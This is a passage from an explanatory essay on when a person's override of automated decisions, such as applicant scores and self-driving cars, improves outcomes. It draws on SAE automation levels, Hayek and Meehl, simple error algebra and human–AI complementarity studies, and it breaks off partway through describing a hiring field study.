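# When a person should have the final say over a hiring score or a self-driving car

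## What does it mean for a person to have the final say, and what might that person know?

Employers use software to rank job applicants, and carmakers use it to steer, brake and accelerate. In many cases a person can still overrule the software. That person has the final say, meaning they can decide the outcome after the software has given its score or chosen its action. An override is a decision that goes against what the software recommended or was doing. The usual argument for leaving the final say with people is that they know things that are hard to put into data and cope better with situations unlike the ones the software learned from.

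Suppose a warehouse company's software scores a job application at 31 out of 100, mainly because the applicant has held four jobs in three years. The company's recruiter has worked in the district for a long time and knows that each job ended because the employer closed its depot, so the recruiter wants to hire the applicant.

Suppose a car is steering itself along a city street and slowing for a red light. A police officer stands in the junction, waving traffic through. The driver sees the officer and accelerates through the light.

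The recruiter and the driver both override the software because of local knowledge, meaning what a person on the spot knows about a particular case, place or moment that the software's data do not contain. The recruiter can take a day and call a former supervisor, while the driver has perhaps two seconds and must already be looking. The driving example is also weaker, because some software already handles it. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) counts obeying a crossing guard among the common situations that the company's driverless taxis manage. This difference in knowledge changes with every software release, so anyone who relies on it has to check it for a given system at a given date.

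### How an applicant score is made

An applicant score is a number, colour or rank that software gives a job applicant. Employers use it to filter applications or put them in order. The classic way to produce one is to fit a rule that connects records of past applicants to the outcome recorded for each.

The method is much older than the software. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* describe a study of 162 students who entered the arts college of the University of Minnesota in the autumn of 1939. The outcome was each student's grades at the end of the first quarter. To make the statistical prediction, a clerk put the values for each student into a two-variable equation and wrote down the result. The clerk needed no opinion about the student. Such an equation has the form

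score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are facts on record about the person (for a job, say, a test result and years of experience) and the b's are weights. Fitting means finding the weights that bring the scores as close as possible to the outcomes that past people actually had, usually by making the sum of the squared differences as small as it can be. A new applicant then gets a score from the same weights. The psychologist Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, summed up the research on rules like this: they predict better than clinical intuition when the outcome and the predictors are all numbers. That condition leaves open what happens when the person knows something that is not among the numbers.

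Commercial products use many more inputs and more flexible rules, and some have a language model compare a CV with a job description without any fitting to the employer's own records. But a fitted rule shows most clearly what a score can miss. What the rule learns depends on the outcome it is fitted to predict. An employer may record whether a new hire stayed a year, how a supervisor rated the work, or only whether an earlier recruiter said yes, in which case the rule learns to imitate earlier recruiters. Outcomes such as staying or performing well exist only for people the employer hired, a problem statisticians call selective labels. In the warehouse example, the weight on frequent job changes may be right on average. The recruiter's point is that this applicant changed jobs for an unusual reason, which the file doesn't record.

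A person can take part in this process before the score is calculated, after it, or only on appeal. Before the score, managers choose which outcome to predict, and an interviewer may enter a rating that becomes one of the x's. This affects the result but doesn't give anyone the final say over it. After the score, a recruiter considers it alongside the application and decides. When people take part only on appeal, the software rejects everyone below a cut-off, and a person reviews a rejection only if the applicant objects.

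What a person sees depends on where they enter the process. If the software hides every application that scores under 40, the recruiter never opens the one at 31 and has the final say only over the applicants who remain. An appeal shifts the burden to the applicant, who has to know that a score existed, guess what lowered it and supply the missing fact. The recruiter's own knowledge of the district's closed depots would then affect the decision only by luck.

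### Who is driving, and who only advises

Driving has a more formal vocabulary, and the engineering body SAE International maintains the standard version. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). A level describes the feature in use, not the car, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in the car park. The final say passes from the driver to the automated system between Levels 2 and 4.

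In Level 2, or supervised driving, the car steers, brakes and accelerates while a person at the wheel must watch and step in when needed. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, that person must always be ready to take control, with or without warning. SAE's own chart, printed in the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), is blunter: "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged." The standard bases roles on how the system is designed, not on how the person behaves. In its example, a driver who neglects the road while adaptive cruise control is running is still the driver. So the person at the wheel has the final say at Level 2 even when they are in no condition to use it.

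At Level 3 the software does all the driving, and the person may stop watching but has to drive again on request. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE updates its levels of driving automation* gives the notice as at least a few seconds. The takeover is the moment the person resumes driving. Because a Level 3 user may be reading, the software has to spot trouble. The user will learn of the officer in the junction only if the software detects that something is wrong, whereas a Level 2 driver should notice the officer unprompted.

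At Level 4, the car operates without a driver within set areas and conditions, and nobody is responsible for taking over. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, adds in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) that the system itself is expected to manage failures and come to a safe stop.

The people involved with these systems have different roles. The supervising driver at Level 2 is usually the car's owner, with an ordinary licence and no special training. A test driver is an employee trained to monitor a car under development from inside it and take over when it makes a mistake. Even if the software is meant for Level 4, the test driver has the final say while in the car. A remote assistant works outside the car and gives information or advice to a driverless car, usually when the car sends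 a request. For instance, if traffic cones are laid out oddly, a Waymo car may send a question about which lane they close. The assistant can view and rewind live camera feeds before answering, or in the hardest cases draw a suggested path for the car.

Often a self-driving car can overrule its remote assistant, not the other way round. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes the assistant's contribution as advice that the driving system can use or reject. It adds that assistants do not continuously monitor the cars, so they cannot override a mistake unless a request has brought it to their screens. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Edward Markey that the truck acts on a suggestion only if and when it can find a safe way to do so. May Mobility's letter to the senator says that its software can reject, adjust or delay what an assistant suggests. All seven companies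 that Markey questioned claimed that their software would ignore dangerous advice, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Tesla is a partial exception because it also lets its remote operators drive the car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour.

Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, disputes the label of adviser, granting that Waymo's assistants are not full remote operators but holding that they are human drivers "in a very real sense". A case in Austin, Texas, in January 2026 gives this view some support. The NTSB found that a Waymo car had stopped for a school bus and sent an assistant a question about whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. The software formally had the final say, but the assistant's answer settled the matter in practice. It is hard to see how it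 could have gone otherwise, because a car that sends a question when it lacks enough information to decide has little basis for rejecting the answer.

### What the person on the spot might know

The idea that people on the spot know things missing from central records is older than either kind of software. The economist Friedrich Hayek used it to argue against central economic planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Besides scientific knowledge of general rules, Hayek argued, there is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place": which machine is idle, whose skill is being wasted, which steamer is about to sail half empty. Statistics cannot include this knowledge, he argued, because compiling them means grouping items that differ in location, quality and other particulars, and a decision may depend on those differences. An applicant score has the same limitation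 if it treats "four jobs in three years" the same way whether four depots closed or the applicant quarrelled with four managers.

Hayek concluded that decisions which depend on such facts should go to the "man on the spot". But he also wrote that local knowledge is useful only if the decision is left to the person who has it or is made with that person's active cooperation, and cooperation need not mean having the final say. The recruiter could enter the depot closures and have the software score the applicant again. Hayek also insisted that the man on the spot cannot decide on local facts alone and needs information about what is happening elsewhere. In a market, prices provide that information in condensed form. An applicant score can do something similar for a recruiter, since it condenses the histories of many people the recruiter never met.

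The analogy fits driving less well, because Hayek's planner was far from the scene and a self-driving car is at it, with cameras pointing in every direction. The remote assistant resembles the planner more than the car does.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, described a different obstacle in *Tacit Knowing* (1962): "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist keeps balance without being able to say how. Anyone can recognize a familiar face, but a description of it would usually fit millions of others. The British police kept a file of 550 facial features for building likenesses, and the result was still only one clue among several. Medical students learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, then have to learn at the bedside what it looks like. Polanyi argued that in each case people rely on many small particulars while attending to the whole they make up,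 and that the skill fails if they turn their attention to the particulars.

Much of what recruiters value is what economists call soft information, which is hard to record as data, such as an impression of how someone works with others. Drivers also use soft information when they sense from how a pedestrian holds their shoulders that the person is about to step into the road.

However, a judgement that someone cannot explain may still be a bad one. Polanyi describes experiments in which people saw nonsense syllables, some of which were followed by an electric shock. They learned to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked which they were. The shocks gave them quick and unmistakable feedback, which recruiters mostly lack. If nobody checks a recruiter's hunches against results, other people cannot tell whether they come from tacit skill or prejudice,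 and the recruiter probably cannot either.

Polanyi's argument has a second limit as support for the human side. It explains why people cannot write down the rule for recognising a face, but software that learns from examples does not need the rule. Engineers gave such software labelled photographs, and it now recognises faces that nobody described to it. Tacit knowledge is therefore a serious obstacle for an application form with boxes to fill in, but less of one for software that has recordings to learn from.

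The best-known case for overriding a formula comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who spent much of his career defending formulas. In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl imagined a good rule for predicting whether a certain professor will go to the cinema. The rule gives a probability of 0.9 for tonight, but someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone sensible would then abandon the 0.9 estimate. The rule has no weight for broken legs because they were so rare in the data behind it, yet this one fact matters more than everything the rule includes.

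A broken leg justifies overriding the formula's prediction for narrow reasons, which Meehl set out in a 1957 article. Anyone can verify that the leg is broken. It is almost certain to keep the professor at home, whatever else is true of him, and no disputed theory is needed to see why. Meehl was not conceding that every person is a special case. Another psychologist, Gordon Allport, had come close to saying that when he argued that even if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80 per cent chance of doing so. If accepted, that argument would rule out applicant scores altogether.

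Few overrides would pass that test. One based on the police officer in the junction nearly would. One based on the closed depots does fairly well, since the recruiter can confirm the closures, but can only infer from them that the applicant will probably stay. One based on a feeling that an applicant is eager for the job fails every part of the test.

Meehl himself, writing with Dawes and David Faust in 1989, reported that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula appear to find too many "broken legs", or exceptions to the formula, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. Real exceptions exist, but whether a person with the final say will do better than the formula depends partly on how well that person can tell them from imagined ones.

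### Four reasons why the software may lack a fact

Sometimes the person knows a fact that nobody recorded. The warehouse company's form has a field for dates of employment but none for reasons for leaving. A driver may know that children cut through a gap in a certain hedge at half past three, which isn't on any map. This is the easiest kind of missing information to add, because the company can put another question on the form and the mapmaker can add a note, and the person then no longer has an advantage.

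Facts that people cannot easily put into words are harder to record. An interviewer may notice how an applicant takes correction during a trial task, but be able to write only "responded well". A driver may see that the cyclist ahead is unsteady and give extra room, but be unable to say how they could tell. A rating box captures some of this, and video captures more if there is software that can learn from it.

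A system may also lack a fact that is easy to record but too new to have reached it. For example, the manager who was to supervise the new hire may have resigned this morning, so the job now calls for someone who can work alone. Or a water main may have burst ten minutes ago and flooded the street. Hayek emphasized this kind of gap most, arguing that economic problems arise only because things change. Faster updates narrow the gap, but a person or machine still has to detect the change first. In hiring this is normally a person, though on the road it may just as well be another car.

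Rarity is a different problem, because the software may already have the relevant fact. An applicant's CV states that she spent six years as a sonar operator on a submarine. The software processes the line, but no earlier applicant had such a job, so none of its weights reflect what that experience implies. A self-driving car comes up behind a house being moved on a trailer at walking pace, with a crew on foot lifting the overhead cables, and its cameras register all of it. These situations are out-of-distribution, meaning they are unlike those in the software's training data. More data helps slowly, since each kind of oddity hardly ever recurs.

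The driver has probably never seen a house on a trailer either. A driver who copes does so by understanding in general what crews, cables and heavy loads are likely to do, without any special knowledge of this street. A person can easily have this ability without local knowledge, or the reverse, though people who argue for the human final say usually treat the two as one advantage. A recruiter who knows the district well may reason badly about an unusual career, and a remote assistant in another state may reason well about a strange scene in a place they know nothing about.

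The reasons also differ in how strongly they support giving a person the final say rather than just a chance to contribute. Someone who knows an unrecorded fact can add it before the software calculates the score. But if the fact arrives at the last minute, or the software has no weight for it, this often isn't possible, and the fact goes unused unless the person makes the decision.

### Better than the person, or better than both

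Whether any of this knowledge improves decisions is a question about results, and it needs a standard of comparison. The demanding standard is complementarity, which means that person and software together do better than either does alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it through losses, a loss being a measure of the errors made over a set of cases. Complementarity holds when

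L(team) < min { L(person), L(software) }

that is, when the team's loss is smaller than the smaller of the other two. Merely beating the unaided person is a weaker result, and it is easy to mistake for the stronger one.

Suppose a recruiter and a software program each make the same 100 yes-or-no decisions, and all errors are equally serious. The recruiter alone gets 30 wrong and the software alone gets 20 wrong. Now the recruiter sees the software's answers, has the final say, and overrides 12 of them. Four overrides correct a mistake and eight introduce one, so the team makes 20 − 4 + 8 = 24 errors. A company that compared this only with the recruiter's original 30 would see an improvement, but accepting all the software's answers would have led to just 20 errors. If eight overrides had been right and four wrong, the team would have made 16 errors, fewer than either the recruiter or the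 software alone. This is called complementarity.

Whether it is harder for a person and software together to outperform the person alone or the software alone depends on the system. Supervised driving software is designed to have a driver and would presumably do badly without one, so the harder comparison is with an ordinary person driving an ordinary car. For a driverless taxi, or an applicant score that already predicts better than recruiters do, the harder comparison is with the software alone.

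Ferrario and colleagues also list the measure's limits. It is relative, so a poor recruiter and a poor score can achieve complementarity by doing slightly better together than either does alone. An overall gain can hide a loss for one group of applicants. The measure also leaves out the effort a gain requires, and a small reduction in errors may not be worth hours of constant monitoring. It can be calculated only once the right answers are known, so a recruiter cannot use it to decide whether to override a score. Even afterwards, it is hard to calculate for hiring and driving, because the company never sees how a rejected applicant would have worked out, and nobody sees what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over.

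## When does a person's extra knowledge make the final decision better?

Whether overrides like the recruiter's improve the result depends on how often the software is wrong, what share of its errors the person corrects, and what share of its correct decisions the person wrongly changes. The same person's judgement can therefore improve the results of a poor system but worsen those of a more accurate one.

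### Corrections and spoiled decisions

Let e be the share of cases that the software gets wrong, h the share of those errors that the person corrects, and f the share of the software's correct decisions that the person turns into wrong ones. Assume for now that every wrong decision costs the same. Overrides then rescue a share e·h of all cases and ruin a share (1 − e)·f, so the final say improves the result when

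e·h > (1 − e)·f

Suppose the software decides 1,000 cases and e is 10 per cent, so it gets 100 wrong and 900 right. A person with an h of 40 per cent corrects 40 of the 100 wrong decisions. If f is 5 per cent, the same person wrongly changes 45 of the 900 right ones. That leaves 900 + 40 − 45 = 895 correct decisions, or 89.5 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for the software alone. If f is only 2 per cent, the person wrongly changes 18 decisions and the total rises to 922, or 92.2 per cent.

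The person who lost half a percentage point was quite good at finding errors. Of their 85 overrides, 40 (47 per cent) were right, compared with 10 per cent for someone overriding cases at random. But when all errors are equally serious, more than half of a person's overrides must be right to improve the results, and this gets harder to achieve as the software improves. The table keeps h at 40 per cent and gives the value that f must stay below.

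| Software's error rate (e) | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Limit on f |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 10% |
| 10% | 40 | 4.4% |
| 1% | 4 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 0.04% |

At an error rate of 1 per cent, 10 decisions in 1,000 are wrong, and the person can correct four of them. If the person also wrongly changes four of the 990 correct decisions, the benefit is cancelled.

These error rates are averages, and the same condition applies within any group of cases. If a score is wrong for 30 per cent of applicants from military careers, a recruiter who corrects 40 per cent of those errors still reduces errors in that group overall, as long as they overturn no more than 17 per cent of the correct decisions. This is the reasoning behind rules that assign some kinds of case to people and the rest to software.

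Telling people to override more freely usually raises both h and f. In a yes-or-no decision, a recruiter who reversed every one would have an h and an f of 100 per cent. Local knowledge is valuable because it can raise h alone. The recruiter who knows which depots closed can reverse the rejections of applicants who worked there and leave the software's decisions on other frequent job-changers unchanged. A recruiter who merely thinks that job changes don't matter will let in some good applicants and some bad ones.

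A person's accuracy when working alone does not reveal h either, because the software's answer may influence them. *From model failure to system harm*, an article on the safety of healthcare AI, describes a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly protect the clinicians from following bad advice.

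### When a missed error costs more than a needless override

In hiring, failing to correct a wrong score and overriding a right one are roughly equally harmful. Either mistake leads the employer to hire someone unsuitable or turn away someone suitable, although the employer may mind an unsuitable hire more, and a suitable applicant will certainly mind being turned away.

On the road the two are far apart. A driver who takes over needlessly usually brakes or steers a little when the software would have coped, and drives on. A driver who misses a real error may hit someone. Let a missed error cost k times as much as a needless override, and let f now stand for the share of the software's correct actions that the driver overrides needlessly. The condition becomes

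k·e·h > (1 − e)·f

If the error rate is 1 per cent, h is 40 per cent and k is 100, f can be as high as 40 per cent. The driver could then take over in two out of every five situations that the car was handling properly and still do more good than harm. This is a strong argument for letting drivers intervene on slight suspicion, but it does not really apply to hiring.

However, braking hard for nothing in front of a lorry can itself cause a crash, so k may be close to 1 for that kind of override. The limit on f is also stricter when the software is very reliable. With one error in 100,000 situations and the same h and k, f has to stay under 0.04 per cent. Because k multiplies h, the left-hand side is zero if the driver is looking at a phone and catches nothing, however severe the crash would be.

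### How much weight a person's estimate deserves

A recruiter often adjusts a score rather than reversing a decision. Suppose the software and the recruiter each estimate how a supervisor will rate an applicant after a year. Both estimates are unbiased, meaning that they are neither too high nor too low on average. The standard error, which is the typical size of a miss, is σₛ for the software and σₚ for the person. If the person's estimate gets weight w and the software's gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined estimate (its average squared error) is

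V = (1 − w)²σₛ² + w²σₚ² + 2w(1 − w)ρσₛσₚ

Here ρ is the correlation between the two sets of errors. It is positive if the person and the software tend to be too high about the same applicants, and negative if one tends to be too high where the other is too low. Setting the derivative of V to zero gives the weight that makes V smallest:

w = (σₛ² − ρσₛσₚ) / (σₛ² + σₚ² − 2ρσₛσₚ)

Economists have used weights of this kind since a 1969 article by Bates and Granger, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022).

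If the software's estimate has a standard error of 1, the recruiter's has a standard error of 2, and their errors are uncorrelated, the best weight for the recruiter's estimate is 0.2. This lowers the variance from the software's 1 to 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8, so a recruiter who typically misses by twice as much as the software can still improve the estimate. The benefit disappears once the recruiter's weight reaches 0.4. Equal weights give a variance of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, which is worse than ignoring the recruiter.

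If the correlation is 0.5, the top line of the formula becomes 1 − 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 0, so the recruiter's best weight is zero. A recruiter who made all the software's errors plus some unrelated ones would have exactly this correlation, so using the recruiter's estimate can't improve on the software's. In general, the less accurate estimate should get a positive weight only if ρ is below σₛ/σₚ. With a correlation of −0.5, the recruiter's best weight rises to 0.29 and the variance drops to 0.43, although the recruiter is no more accurate than before.

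A correlation is hard to estimate from a short record. *Forecast combinations* reports that forecasters who ignored correlations often did better than those who tried to estimate them. Ignoring a real correlation still makes the combined estimate less accurate. A company that gave the recruiter a weight of 0.2 when the true correlation was 0.5 would get a variance of 1.12.

In a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants who were given no formula put a weight of about 0.65 on advice from an "enterprise AI" and about 0.55 on advice from a human expert. In the AI case, that leaves roughly 0.35 for their own first guess, with a wide margin of uncertainty. In the example with uncorrelated errors, a weight of 0.35 on the person's own guess would still bring a small gain, but a much higher weight would bring a loss.

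A single weight also doesn't suit local knowledge, because a person has it about only some cases. The recruiter should move far from the score for the applicant from the closed depots and hardly at all for an applicant known only from the CV. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* tested whether people do this. Participants saw an algorithm's predictions of demand for 20 products and made their own, sometimes with useful information that the algorithm lacked. They tended to give the algorithm's prediction the same weight every time, so they relied on it too much when they had extra information and too little when they didn't. This raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent.

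Changing the task weakened the habit. Telling participants which inputs the algorithm used, but not how it worked, cut the error by 25 per cent. Steering them towards using only their private information when they departed from the algorithm cut it by 34 per cent. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, asking people how far their private information should move the prediction gave more accurate results than asking for a full forecast of their own. A full forecast requires people to process the data that the algorithm already has, which they do inconsistently. For the warehouse company, this suggests asking recruiters what the score has missed and how much it matters, rather than asking for a score of their own.

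### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, split the effect of AI help into the information it adds and the mistakes people make in combining it with their own. If H is what the person knows and A is the software's output, their central result is

loss of person alone − loss of person with software = v(A | H) − penalty

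The term v(A | H) is the most that an ideal user who already has H could gain from A. The penalty measures how far the real person's decisions are from the ideal user's. With squared errors, it is the average squared gap between the two. Software makes a person's decisions worse whenever the penalty is larger than v(A | H).

A system that reads the same X-ray as an expert may be accurate but add almost nothing to what the expert knows. A system can also add a lot even when its result is weak evidence by itself. In an example from Amin and colleagues, one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. Considered alone, a flag from either one means only a 6.5 per cent chance of disease, too low to justify treatment. If they use different evidence and both raise a flag, the chance is 83.1 per cent.

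Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. For example, a recruiter who likes an applicant's degree may see a high score based largely on the same degree and take it as confirmation, which counts the degree twice.

To measure the damage, Amin and colleagues imagine a large pool of equally useful clues, of which the person sees some and the software sees some. The overlap λ is the share of the software's clues that the person already has. Precision is one divided by variance, so a higher figure means better information. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows at the start, τₕ that of the person's clues and τₐ that of the software's. A person who ignores the overlap has an expected loss of

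1/T + 2λτₐ/T², where T = τ₀ + τₕ + τₐ

If all three precisions are 1, the person alone and the software alone each have a loss of 0.5. Together their loss is 0.33 if they share no clues and 0.44 if the person already has half of the software's clues. If the person has three quarters of them, the loss is 0.5 again, and with any more overlap the pair does worse than either would alone.

In the model, if the software improves while the person stays the same, a pair with an overlap of 0.45 does best until the software's information is about one and a half times as precise as the person's. After that, the software does better alone. With an overlap of 0.67, the pair does best only while the software's precision is between about 0.7 and 1.1 times the person's. Below that range the software misleads the person, and above it the software does better alone. With an ideal user, the software would never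 do better alone, because the user would discount the shared clues and keep the new ones. Amin and colleagues conclude that software alone will eventually do better than the pair if software keeps improving and people get no better at using it.

That conclusion depends on the overlap staying stable. They argue that it will stay roughly stable as long as the software draws on the same pool of clues, but that new sensors or working habits could change it. A recruiter can presumably reduce the overlap by spending less time on the CV, which the software has already processed, and more time phoning former supervisors.

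The model assumes that people know how accurate each source is and make only this one mistake, but real people make others. Agarwal and colleagues studied radiologists with AI assistance. In their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), they attribute the disappointing results partly to correlation neglect and partly to radiologists giving the AI's information too little weight compared with their own.

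### When nobody knows how good the advice is

In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) consider a person who does not know how closely an AI system's predictions track the truth. This is common, since models change often and people keep using them for new tasks. If the person knew all the correlations, any new information in the AI's prediction would be useful. Without that knowledge, they need a rule that improves on their own estimate across the range of AI accuracy they consider possible.

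Such a rule exists if the AI's predictions have at least some minimum positive relation to the truth and its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the person's. The person uses their own estimate to work out what the AI should predict, compares that with its actual prediction, and adjusts their estimate slightly in the direction of the difference. If the AI's answer is higher than expected, the truth is probably higher too, because the AI tends to err low when the person errs high. This inference can fail when the errors are positively correlated, because the error that inflated the person's estimate may also have inflated the AI's, and raising the estimate further would then make it worse.

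A mild positive correlation still leaves some room. Let γ be the largest covariance between the two sets of errors that the person considers possible (covariance is correlation before rescaling), and δ the smallest covariance between the AI's predictions and the truth. A rule that is sure to help exists only if

γ < δ × (variance of the person's errors / variance of the person's estimates)

The fraction is small for an accurate person, so they have little room to benefit safely. Byun and Wilder see this as a move towards automation, since the person then relies on the AI more because of their own weakness than because the two are well matched.

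They compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, OpenAI models that newer ones have since overtaken. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, GPT-5's errors had a correlation of 0.963 with the human errors. On predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments, the correlation was 0.216. The ForecastBench figure may be misleadingly high. The raw human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514, and if the questions were all yes-or-no, answering "50 per cent" every time would have given an error of only 0.25. A fault that large, if it affected most answers, could raise the correlation by itself.

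Byun and Wilder also prompted the models to correct likely human errors or to argue against the obvious answer. Of the 12 combinations of prompt and task, only the contrarian prompt on the survey experiments turned the correlation negative. Combining the forecasts in that case lowered the mean squared error from 0.00524 to 0.00490.

That comparison is between a person with AI and the same person without it. For an employer who has a good record of the software's accuracy but none of the recruiter's, the roles are reversed and the algebra is the same. The employer would therefore want evidence that the recruiter and the software misjudge different applicants. A recruiter who learned from the same CVs and past hires as the software may well misjudge the same ones.

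### What the experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known summary of experiments on these questions, though it covers an earlier generation of systems. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper puts different tasks on one scale using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average results divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples.

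Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Compared with the better of the two, combinations did worse in decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). The estimate for creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, was positive (g = 0.19), but it rests on only 34 results and is compatible with no gain. Hiring and driving decisions both look more like the decision tasks.

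Results differed most by whether the person or the AI was better alone. Combining the two beat the person alone when the person was better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). People made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the software. They illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55 per cent for people and 69 per cent for the two together. The AI was also right 73 per cent of the time at identifying birds from photographs, but people were right 81 per cent of the time and the two together 90 per cent.

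To raise accuracy from 73 to 90 per cent on the bird photographs, participants must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's errors, even if they changed none of its correct answers. On the hotel reviews, they must have made at least 5 per cent of its correct answers wrong. In both tasks, however, participants judged the same review or photograph as the AI. They could use general knowledge and a good eye, but they had nothing like a recruiter's knowledge of closed depots, so the experiment is a weak test of how much local knowledge can help.

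Results also varied enormously between experiments, and the average loss is less certain than it looks. A later paper on how people can oversee AI systems, *Confirmation bias* (2025), points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall gain or loss. It also describes a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues that is relevant to the claim that people help most with unfamiliar cases. On three difficult tasks with examples unlike the AI's training data, people working with AI did no better than the AI alone.

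Another objection is that the participants had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had one session, about 30 trials and no practice, and only 10 of the 74 told participants the right answer after each case. When participants got both this feedback and explanations of the AI's output, human–AI combinations tended to outperform the better of the two working alone (g = 0.30, though the data are also compatible with no gain). With explanations but no feedback, the combinations did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31).

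None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. Still, it fits the idea that people have to learn where the software fails before they can override it well. This is hard for recruiters, who don't see how rejected applicants would have done and wait months to see how a new hire turns out. Drivers get faster feedback when the car makes a visible mistake, but good software makes few mistakes for them to learn from.

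People working with newer AI still do worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers by late October 2026. As in the 2024 analysis, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But in the 171 results that allowed a comparison with the better of the two, combinations did worse (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without the outlying experiments). The two analyses share almost no papers, which makes their agreement more convincing.

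The finding on dividing work between people and AI did change. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had assigned each of them separate parts of a task in advance, too few to show a reliable benefit. In the newer set, combinations that divided the work did better on both comparisons. This doesn't establish that the division caused the improvement, but it fits the experiments on private information, where people did best when they supplied only what the algorithm lacked. The newer set excludes simple predictive models, including the classic kind of applicant score, so evidence on whether recruiters improve on such a score has to come from hiring itself.

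## Do recruiters who overrule an applicant score hire better people?

The most direct field evidence comes from 15 companies that showed their hiring managers a score for each applicant and let them hire whomever they liked. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found that the managers who most often went against the score hired people who left sooner. This is weaker evidence against giving people the final say if those managers had useful knowledge that the score lacked, or if the economists couldn't tell which decisions were really overrides.

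### A three-colour test at 15 companies

All 15 companies were filling the same kind of low-skilled service job. Hoffman and colleagues could not name the job, but they compare it to data entry, marking standardised tests or call-centre work. Each employee works alone on essentially one task. The median employee stayed 99 days, and one in six left after only a month. New employees spend their first weeks in paid training, so an early departure is expensive. The economists therefore used job tenure as their main measure of a good hire.

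Applicants filled in a long online questionnaire about their computer skills, personality, cognitive skills and likely behaviour in various work situations. The company that sold the test had correlated earlier applicants' answers with their later performance. Its algorithm used those correlations to rate each new applicant green for high potential (48 per cent of applicants), yellow for moderate potential (32 per cent) or red for the lowest rating (20 per cent). Employers encouraged managers to consider the colour but did not require them to follow it. Managers could also still use résumés and interviews.

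The colours predicted tenure. Among people who had already left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. The companies introduced the test at different sites at different times, so similar hires could be compared with and without it. People hired with the test stayed just over 25 per cent longer. So managers who had the score and the final say did better than managers without a score, but the companies might have done better still by following the score every time.

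### How to count an exception

To study the overrides, Hoffman and colleagues used about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers from the period after the test came in. They call it an exception when a manager hires a yellow applicant while a green one goes unhired, or hires a red applicant while a yellow or green one goes unhired. They count exceptions within a pool, meaning the applicants whom one manager was considering at one site in one month:

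exception rate = [Yₕ × Gₙ + Rₕ × (Gₙ + Yₙ)] / largest possible number of exceptions

G, Y and R are the numbers of green, yellow and red applicants. The letter h marks applicants the manager hired, and n marks those the manager did not hire.

Suppose a pool has 10 green, 5 yellow and 5 red applicants, and the manager hires three greens and one yellow. The yellow was hired ahead of seven greens, which counts as seven exceptions. The most extreme choice would have been four reds, each hired ahead of 15 better-scoring people, for a total of 60 exceptions. The exception rate is 7/60, or 12 per cent. If the fourth hire had been a red, it would have been 12/60, or 20 per cent. Dividing by the maximum stops a manager from seeming to overrule the score often just because the pool was large or contained few greens.

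Managers overrode the test often, at an average rate of 22 per cent. Some overrode it much more than others, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points between managers.

### Why good overrides should lengthen tenure

A manager might hire a yellow over a green because of something promising in the interview, or because the two of them support the same football team. The company sees the same decision either way. Hoffman and colleagues separate the two reasons with a simple model, in which a manager's satisfaction from hiring an applicant is

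U = (1 − k)a + kb

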